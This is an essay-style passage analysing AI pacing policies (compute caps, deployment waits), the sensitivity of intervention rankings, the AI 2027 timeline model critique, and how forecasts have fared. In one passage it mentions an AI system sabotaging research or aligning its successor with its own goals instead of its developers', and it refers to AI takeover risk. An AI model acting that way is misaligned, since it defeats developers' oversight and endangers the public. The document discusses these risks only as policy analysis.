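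*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work that included alignment. The estimate for the pretraining delay does not cover the resulting loss of labour in capability research or the gain in safety research.

### How a compute cap slows research

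A cap starts to slow research immediately, whether or not AI is doing much of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes it possible to estimate the initial effect:

Speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Reducing the share of compute for capabilities from 66% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its former research compute. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about 51% of its former speed. In practice it would fall further, because the company also has to run its automated researchers on the remaining compute. At half speed, research that would have taken a year takes two. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay is therefore plausible if the intelligence explosion would otherwise begin about a year after the cap starts.

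The cap applies to a share of compute, so the permitted amount rises as the company buys more chips. Suppose total compute triples every year, which is another invented figure. A company that cuts research from 66% to 15% of its compute then has as much research compute as it had 16 months earlier, and the lag stays at 16 months while that growth continues. If compute also sets the pace of algorithmic progress, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, the delay to AI progress would level off at about 16 months too. If compute doubled each year instead, the lag would be about 26 months.

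The relative value of caps and waits depends partly on why research has been speeding up. A wait reduces only the help that researchers get from AI, while a cap also reduces the number of experiments. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. After accounting for this growth in compute, he puts the share due to AI below 50%. He thinks this favours rules that restrict research compute.

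The conclusion is sensible for the direct effects. But if Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, a wait that reduced their productivity would also give the company less reason to buy compute. Some of the acceleration that Tadepalli attributes to compute would then depend on AI.

### Choosing between a cap and a wait

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. They would ideally combine a cap with a wait or freeze, but if one policy were significantly more feasible politically, they would support that one. They think it very possible that they will change their minds.

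The two policies nearly tie even though the cap delays AI by a year and the wait by only a few months. But the 15% cap is severe, removing more than three quarters of the research compute in Larsen and Dean's illustration, while a wait of 60 to 90 days is mild. The AI Futures Project itself proposes letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Extending the curve through Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about seven months. This extrapolation is weak, since it rests on two points and seven months is well outside the range they cover, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the chosen settings.

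The timing of the delay may matter more than its length. The AI Futures Project compared its nine-month rule with a rule requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. The modellers assumed that the published safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than these minimums while AI is less capable, and slower progress once it is more capable.

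Delay is probably more useful late in AI development, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can contribute more to alignment research. The AI Futures Project accepts that a constant cap adds most of its delay too early. A company could tighten the cap as AI improves, but someone would then have to measure AI ability reliably and decide when to tighten it.

A wait has two other benefits that a date doesn't measure. It postpones the moment when an AI system can sabotage research or align its successor with its own goals instead of its developers'. It can also lead companies to release a model to the public before using it in their own research, which gives society more warning of what AI can do. A uniform wait, which covers public release as well as internal use, would not have this second benefit.

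The case for a cap is that it works immediately and auditors can check it by counting compute. To enforce a wait, auditors also have to look at what an AI system is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks such checks are feasible with some practice.

A cap that begins early also adds more time before AI automates software engineering than after. Whether that is good depends on when most of the danger comes. The forecasters all support aggressive pacing from roughly the Automated Coder onwards, but when they published *How to pace the US frontier* they disagreed about whether to begin it immediately. They agreed that a moderate trial was worthwhile even then, because an early start would give regulators practice and set a precedent.

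Some proposals slow development only if a company fails to meet a condition. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain levels of ability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project had earlier described a limit on assessed risk as the ideal system if regulators ran it well, because companies could go faster when it was safe and would have a reason to choose safer designs. But it worried about subjective assessments and pressure from companies, and it prefers compute caps for now. A simulator can't estimate the delay from a conditional rule unless someone assumes how often companies would fail to meet the condition.

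### What people do with the extra time

None of the estimates in the table includes the benefit of the delay. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that his current proposals would add much less time than that. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Larsen and Dean expect that a year would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to arrange a more durable policy.

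Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, without arguing, that careful work by companies can make the risk very small. This disagreement about alignment difficulty affects the value of a delay far more than the difference between 126 days and five months does.

A cap on capabilities work frees compute but doesn't determine how much of it goes to safety. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, reducing capabilities work from 66% to 20% of compute frees 46 percentage points. Of those, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to systems that check for misuse, and 7 to research that doesn't improve capabilities. A government could require a larger share for safety, as the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum would.

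Gan gives a reason not to judge these policies by delay alone. In that model, moving compute from customers to safety early, without delaying AI, brings the probability of catastrophe within one percentage point of the lowest achieved by any tested rule that also cuts capability research. This result holds for one limit on customers' losses and relies on the optimistic assumption that the danger ends at the final milestone. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years, extra compute over 18 months can't replace the missing time.

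### How other countries respond

The dates in the table apply to companies that follow the rules. If American companies reach a milestone 12 months late but a Chinese developer that was six months behind keeps to its original schedule, the world gets only six extra months. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months. It expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. It estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

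On these figures, even the 60–90 day wait could use up much of the raw lead by the time of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the 15% cap could use up all of it. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone, but that an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

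In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more confident about the United States acting alone, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates a smaller lead between individual companies, with a leading American company having about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of AI ability. An American company could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, then match China's pace with only part of its compute.

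This argument works better for a temporary slowdown than for a permanent 15% cap. If speed again scales with roughly the square root of compute, cutting research compute to 23% of its former level would reduce the American company's speed from 1.9 times that of its unrestricted Chinese counterpart to about 0.9 times, at least until it loosened the cap. Parrack also discusses the possibility that China pools its companies' compute or that export controls fail, either of which would weaken the case further.

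Parrack and the AI Futures Project both think that slowing down while improving security might protect the American lead, because a country gains little by racing ahead if its best model is then stolen. Parrack adds that going too fast has already set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A baseline that leaves out such delays would overstate how much time a company loses by being careful.

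### What enforcement requires

In the simulations, policies start on time and companies follow them. Larsen and Dean describe what verifying compliance with a cap would require. Companies would log every computing job, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, for example every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the results. Classification is difficult because much research improves both safety and capabilities, so Larsen and Dean count any such work towards the cap.

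Lifland argues that waiting periods need the same compute accounts as a cap, because an auditor must know what all of a company's compute is being used for to confirm that no restricted model is doing AI research. A waiting period therefore has the main administrative burden of a cap, even though the rule isn't written in terms of compute.

Larsen and Dean believe that strong auditing could limit the error in these accounts to about 6%, even if companies were under great pressure to misreport. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company that appears to meet a 15% cap could be using 21%. With the exponent of 0.45 from Tadepalli's formula, its software research would be about 16% faster than at the cap. This would shorten the year's delay but not eliminate it. The same error would matter much more under the stricter 5% allowance for capabilities, because the company could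 be using more than twice its permitted compute.

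## Finding the assumptions that decide the ranking

Almost all the delay estimates for caps and waiting periods come from one group's takeoff model, so a mistake in that model's structure would affect nearly all of them. Before relying on any ranking, a funder needs to know how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the modeller's choices. The invented example of choosing between alignment research and a delay policy is simple enough to show the main tests. With all four combinations of timeline and difficulty equally likely, research scored 2.25 points and the delay policy scored 1.75.

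### Changing one input at a time

The modeller varies one input across the range that informed people consider plausible, holds the others fixed, and records how far one intervention leads the other. In this table, a negative number means that delay is ahead.

| Input | Range tried | Research's lead at the low end | Research's lead at the high end | Value at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
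| Chance of a short timeline | 20–80% | 1.7 | −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Chance of hard alignment | 20–80% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 75% |
| Effect of delay if short and hard | 2–8 points | 1.25 | −0.25 | 7 points |
| Effect of research if long and hard | 1–7 points | −0.25 | 1.25 | 2 points |
| Effect of research if short and easy | 1–3 points | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 points |

The funder can stop worrying about the last row, since no value in its range changes the decision. The funder should test whether an assumption changes which option leads, not how much it changes each option's total. For instance, the assumed size of the future can multiply both totals a thousandfold without changing their order.

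Testing small changes to the inputs isn't enough either, because some inputs have thresholds, as the returns parameter *r* does at 1. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a playground where users can try different values in Davidson's takeoff model.

### Changing inputs together

Suppose the chance of a short timeline is 60%. Research still leads, by 0.1 points. If instead the chance of hard alignment is 65%, research leads by 0.2. But if both are true, delay leads by about 0.3, which nobody would discover by changing one input at a time. Writing *p* for the chance of a short timeline and *h* for the chance of hard alignment, and treating them as independent:

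Research's lead = 2 − p + h − 6ph

The last term makes the effect of each input depend on the other.

A Monte Carlo simulation can vary both *p* and *h*. If every value from 20% to 80% is equally plausible for each, delay wins in about 26% of the runs. The modeller can then calculate how much of the variance in the lead, a measure of its spread, is due to each assumption. For *p*, the modeller groups the runs by their value of *p*, averages the lead within each group, and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance. Here *p* accounts for 76% of the variance, *h* for 19%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 5%.

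These shares depend on the range the modeller gives each input. If the modeller were more confident about timelines and let *p* vary only from 45% to 55%, the share for *p* would fall to 10%. An input entered as a single fixed number gets a share of zero, even if that number is very uncertain.

### Linking inputs

In the example so far, timeline and difficulty are unrelated. Suppose instead that alignment is hard in 80% of the short-timeline cases and 20% of the long ones, perhaps because AI that arrives soon would come from methods nobody understands well. The overall chances of a short timeline and of hard alignment are both still 50%.

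| Scenario | Research | Delay | Probability, unlinked | Probability, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hard | 1 | 5 | 25% | 40% |
| Short, easy | 2 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Long, hard | 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Long, easy | 2 | 0 | 25% | 40% |

Delay now beats research, 2.2 points to 1.8, because the link makes the scenario where delay does best more likely and the one where research does best less likely. The ranking reverses once alignment is hard in more than two thirds of the short cases and fewer than one third of the long ones. A link in the other direction would strengthen the case for research. If alignment were hard in 20% of the short cases and 80% of the long ones, research would win by 2.7 to 1.3.

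A funder who can't estimate the correlation between inputs can still run the model with a positive correlation, a negative one and none. If the top-ranked intervention changes, the ranking depends on the assumption that the inputs are independent.

Inputs to real models can be strongly linked. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the feedback from improving research taste was at least as strong as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where coding automation arrived in 2027. The modellers built in part of this link by specifying that AI systems that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. The 35% therefore partly reflects that assumption, and a user can rerun the model without it to see how much the figure changes.

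### Replacing a curve: the AI 2027 critique

Changing the form of an equation is harder than changing a number, and modellers do it less often. The best-documented case involves the timeline model published with *AI 2027*, which estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

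The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's time horizon trend. The forecasters gave roughly 40–45% to steady exponential growth and about the same to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They had not published an equation for the faster curve, so titotal derived one:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon (15 minutes), T₀ is the length of the first doubling (4.5 months), and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last (10%). The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

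The starting data matter little. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder. At 2,000 working hours per year, the curve reaches that horizon from 15 minutes in about 37 months. From 15 *nanoseconds*, a starting point 60 billion times lower, it takes about 45 months. If the horizon instead doubled steadily every 4.5 months, the lower starting point would add 13 years.

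A Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, which also includes AI speeding up research. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, probably because the runs with slower curves did depend on the starting point.

All of this matters more because the arguments for the curve are weak, according to titotal. One was a recent speedup in the trend, which could support many different curves. Another, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, pointed towards slower growth. The forecasters also claimed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. That matches a 10% shortening, but they had no measurements to support it. The 10% was also fixed in every run, so an analysis of variance would have attributed none of the variation to it, even though it was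 one of the most influential numbers in the model.

To show how little METR's 11 data points could settle, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six more curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave arrival times for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never. A good test for any model that extrapolates is to fit another curve that matches the past about as well and check whether the conclusion still holds.

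The model also had problems that no choice of curve would fix. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its forecasters thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. In the model's other version, the write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the code used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand.

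### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo first replied in a comment that the critique would not significantly move their median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), appeared in December.

The mismatch with the past came largely from a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research 3.06-fold instead of the intended 1.87-fold. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. The forecasters made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of their own. These moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

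A correction of this size can change what a funder should do. If "short timeline" in the example means before 2028, and short timelines are still linked to hard alignment, delay and research break even when the chance of a short timeline is 42%. At 55%, the funder should pay for delay, which beats research by 2.4 points to 1.7. At 30%, research wins by 2.0 to 1.4.

The forecasters kept the faster-than-exponential curve. They argued that horizons must eventually become infinite, and they also expected skills such as planning and noticing mistakes to carry over from one long task to another, which would make later doublings easier. Lifland decided that the original 45% probability of faster-than-exponential growth had been too low. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he put it at about 90%, with a wide spread over how much faster, but called the shape of the curve "very hard" to set.

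They replied that titotal's nanosecond test had changed the starting point without changing the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable system should start with a much longer doubling time. On the same curve, a system at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and nearly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. Lowering the starting point therefore adds either eight months or a century and a half, depending on whether the modeller makes the doubling time depend on the date or on the system's ability.

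The forecasters' answer doesn't supply evidence for the 10%, though they are right that related inputs should change together. For the replacement model, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps without looking at what his answers implied, then chose a median shortening of 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the change from 10% to 8% alone moves the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56. His intuitions suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons, but he found no better curve that was equally simple.

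The two sides disagree about what to do when the evidence is this weak. titotal would avoid basing life decisions on such models and look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree about looking for such plans, but reply that "extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next thousand years, or taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies. These two meanings lead to very different plans, so someone still has to choose numbers.

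### Adding a missing cause

The replacement model, released the same month, shows how much an omitted cause can matter. With median settings and the faster curve, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New values for inputs, mostly about the time horizon trend | 1 year later |
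| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year later |

The old model left out experiment compute completely. The modellers had also assumed, without noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. Correcting that assumption accounts for part of the two years in the second row. Only about 0.6 years of the whole change came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. New data can still matter. Three months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half, mainly because of faster progress in coding.

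In the four-scenario example, one missing cause is a rival country that ignores the delay policy. If its progress halved the policy's benefit in every scenario, then with the linked probabilities delay would fall from 2.2 points to 1.1, and research would be ahead again at 1.8. A modeller looking for such omissions should concentrate on causes that affect one option much more than the other, because something that halved both benefits would leave the ranking unchanged.

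### What better information is worth

A funder who finds that the ranking depends on a doubtful input can pay to learn more about it before choosing. The value of that information is how much better the funder expects the choice to turn out as a result.

In the unlinked example, a funder who must choose now picks research and gets 2.25 points. A funder who knew the timeline would pick delay if it were short and research if it were long, and get 3 points either way. Knowing the timeline is therefore worth 0.75 points. The same calculation for alignment difficulty gives 0.25 points. If benefits are proportional to spending, the funder could spend up to a quarter of the budget on learning the timeline and still do at least as well as by choosing now.

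Real forecasts are less reliable than that. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time, whether predicting a short or a long timeline, is worth 0.35 points. One who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even if they forecast a short timeline, the probability of one would stay below the 62.5% needed to change the decision.

With the linked probabilities, the timeline and the difficulty are each evidence about the other, which changes these values. Knowing the timeline is now worth 1.1 points and knowing the difficulty is worth 0.9, but knowing both is worth only 1.2.

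The method works for structural questions too. If the funder gives even odds to the linked and unlinked versions, research is barely ahead, by 2.03 points to 1.98, and finding out which version is correct would be worth 0.2 points. That is almost as much as learning whether alignment is hard would be worth in the unlinked version, and the structural question might be cheaper to investigate.

### Why more simulations don't remove structural doubt

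Monte Carlo simulation runs the same equations many times with different randomly drawn inputs. A million runs give a more precise average than a thousand, but every run of the *AI 2027* model contained the same bug and assumed that ideas don't get harder to find. The spread of results therefore reflected only uncertainty about the inputs the forecasters had chosen to vary.

Modellers can include several forms and give each a probability, as these forecasters did with their curves. This is an improvement, but it covers only the forms the modellers thought of, and the probabilities are guesses too. Reporting each form's result separately also helps. In the nanosecond test, some runs ended within a few years and others took decades, so the median of 2035 described neither group.

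Lifland also adjusted his forecast by hand. In December 2025 he moved his own median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and was glad of it afterwards. Moving a date is a crude but reasonable way to allow for unknown errors. A ranking can't be adjusted in the same way, because nobody knows which option an unknown error favours.

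### Comparing differently built models

If two models built in different ways rank the same intervention first, the ranking is less likely to come from a quirk of either model. How much less likely depends on which assumptions they share. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both take their compute requirement from the same comparison with the brain that Cotra used, so an error in that comparison would affect all three models.

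METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) started from the AI Futures Project's larger model, so its similar median of late 2032 only weakly confirms that model's result. Most of the simpler model's simulations still have research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, so predicting very rapid progress doesn't seem to require all the larger model's components.

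Extrapolating revenue is a more independent method because it doesn't use time horizons, so a flaw in METR's tests would not affect it. The AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. This method is much cruder than a takeoff model, and growth could easily slow.

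People who predict similar dates can still rank interventions differently. Two people could both expect superintelligence in 2032 but disagree about whether catastrophe requires many failures or only one, which can change the value of the same programme from 2 points to 18. Testing a ranking requires running the same interventions through both people's models, with the same baseline and measure of benefit. If the models disagree, it is usually better to start by changing one into the other a piece at a time, to find the piece that reverses the order, than by averaging them. The year-by-year comparison of the two AI Futures Project models used this method for a date rather than a ranking.

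### Signs of a fragile ranking

Reasonable people using the same model may rank different interventions first. The *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed about whether a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of six weeks or ten years, and a third set of inputs, from the forecasting group FutureSearch, gave a median arrival date of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. If a funder's choice depends on which of them is right, the funder can't yet rank the interventions.

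One intervention's lead over another is also suspect if it is smaller than the change caused by the model's last correction. A result is suspect if it stays the same when somebody replaces the data with absurd values, unless the modeller can explain why. Readers with access to the code can check whether the calculation uses the data in the write-up.

The hardest problem to detect is a modeller choosing inputs because the answer looked right. One commenter on titotal's critique argued that if a forecast is very sensitive to parameters chosen by feel, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. Modellers can guard against this by writing down their inputs and the ranges they will test before they see which intervention wins.

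## Checking the models against events

When modellers write down their inputs in advance, other people can check them later. The inputs, such as spending, compute growth and algorithmic efficiency, are the easiest part of a model to check. Data now exist for some intermediate results too, including the length of the tasks AI can do, the share of research it has automated and AI companies' revenue. Nobody can yet check predictions of the final results, which are full automation and catastrophe. GATE's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 can be checked in about a year.

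The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is very weak evidence for choosing between models. Suppose one model gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 and another gave 0.01%. The chance of no catastrophe was then 99% under the first model and 99.99% under the second, so observing none raises the odds of the second model relative to the first by only about 1%.

### Cotra's inputs and dates

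Cotra's largest known error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. The 2020 report on biological anchors assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a 5- to 11-fold fall over seven years. The compute needed to match GPT-2 actually fell 700-fold in that time, halving about every nine months. It may have been unusually easy to reduce the compute needed to match a small, old model, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

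Cotra's forecast of spending was more accurate. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, and most outside estimates for the largest runs that year are in the hundreds of millions.

The algorithmic error matters more because it compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending and hardware triple physical compute every year and that advanced AI needs a billion times today's effective compute. Closing the gap would take about 15 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and about ten at the GPT-2 rate.

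In 2022, two years after the original report, Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Much of that change came from Cotra's judgement that an AI system which mainly automates AI research would be enough to transform the world. Such a system might need less training than one that can do everything. If transformative AI arrives this decade, the 2050 median will have been far too late, but the original forecast as a whole will look less bad, since it gave a roughly 15% chance of arrival by 2036.

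### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to grade because it contains dated predictions for the near future. Its authors graded the first of these themselves, estimating a pace of progress for each, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario. If a change that was predicted to take six months took nine, the pace is 67%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65%.

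| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for time horizons also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical trajectory from the *AI 2027* timeline model, but at 66% of the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error.

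The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic cited this score in questioning the 65%. One of the authors replied that the score was low mostly because they had changed their estimate of the starting point. After they wrote the scenario, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The authors later lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was close to their original estimate for its start.

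A pace of 65% is also a smaller miss than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario at publication as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028. Assuming 65% of the scenario's pace and slower growth in compute and staff, the graders expected takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, and the start of that period is close to Kokotajlo's forecast. Anyone who planned around 2027 as the central date was using the scenario in a way its authors had advised against, although the title made that mistake easier to make.

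Independent grading has been patchier. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% on the coding test in late September and called the prediction remarkably close. It put Claude Opus 4.1 at 80%, while the scenario's authors put it at 74.5%. The higher figures probably come from letting the model make several attempts and pick the best. The scenario started from 72%, so by August AI had made either a fifth or three fifths of the predicted gain, depending on the testing method.

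By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, or roughly 75%. Some of the improvement came from leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. The scenario's predictions of events for mid-2026 were less accurate than its quantitative predictions. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario described. The least accurate quantitative prediction was for public concern about AI, measured by a survey. A reader pointed out that this has little bearing on how fast AI improves, and Kokotajlo's team might reasonably have left it out of the pace estimate.

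The speedup from AI, which had been the weakest measure, then became one of the strongest. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that METR's findings at Anthropic, if correct, put this speedup five months ahead of the scenario. A single measure can therefore go from 17% of the expected pace to ahead of schedule within a year, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from any one grading.

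### How other forecasters did

Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts shows whether a reader would have done better to rely on one of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which participants predicted several of the same quantities. Like *AI 2027*, they were too optimistic about the coding test, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best was 81%. They were also too cautious about revenue, as *AI 2027* was, and underestimated the leading AI companies' combined total by a factor of about two.

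Over a longer period, forecasters more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it. Developments that company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Like the company leaders' forecasts, *AI 2027* seems to have been too fast but closer than most.

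Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete depend on which tasks people measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. A prediction of "a one-month horizon by the end of 2026" that doesn't name the tasks could therefore be right for some tasks and wrong for others.

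Some evidence also bears on the shape of the trend, the main point of dispute over the *AI 2027* timeline model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to part of the historical data and compared how well each predicted the rest. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The forecasters were right that a steady exponential fitted to the older data would be too slow. But the acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, and a jump from one new technique doesn't show that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last.

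### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later through 2025 and then earlier through 2026. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out, and the end of 2029 by August. The table gives more recent medians, which are for different milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
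|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model structure |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | A faster time horizon trend |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Little change | Little change | New methods, similar dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The dates moved later that winter mostly because of the judgements behind the new model's structural assumptions, and only slightly because of new data on time horizons.

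In April, by contrast, three of the four reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for their update involved data: a new version of METR's tests, results for three more AI models, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. The fourth was that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The data probably account for most of the change in his median. As a rough estimate, on a steady trend that starts from a one-hour horizon, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the milestone forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. His median moved by less than that total because his model's trend isn't steady. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, though the update mentions no change to his requirement.

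Even the doubling time was partly a choice. Kokotajlo and Lifland had seen the same test results, but Kokotajlo settled on 4 months and Lifland on 4.5, a difference that adds about six months to the time needed for the same gain in capability. New data later moved both forecasts but did not resolve their disagreement. When a reader of the August update complained that their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had not drawn closer together, a member of the team agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

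The November change was the largest for the time it took. In less than three months, Kokotajlo went from even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 to expecting one in 2027, and the group's estimates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 by then ranged from 35% to 65%. The main cause was the METR report, whose headline figures combine data with a good deal of judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the measured speedup since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The forecasters got their 1.7-fold speedup by combining that measurement with METR's guess that about 80% of the speedup was due to AI.

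They also tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over one unusual year.

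In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He argues that forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace of development. This criticism of their method seems fair. If the forecasters had expected METR to confirm what the companies were saying, they should have made most of the change before the report.

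Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the second step, from an automated AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything else. METR studied how far AI is automating AI research, not whether the second step would quickly follow. People with long timelines often doubt that it would, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The forecasters' model treats the later milestone as more of the same kind of progress, so it counts evidence about the first step as evidence about the second. Tadepalli's argument is a strong objection to the 35–65% range but has little effect on the date for automated research.

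The forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, which the group made clear only in August. If companies slow down and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, nobody can call the forecast wrong without first estimating how much delay the slowdown caused.

### Research automation in late 2026

OpenAI's figures are a useful check because they describe real work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. That target is later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, although OpenAI's automated researcher would still work under human supervision.

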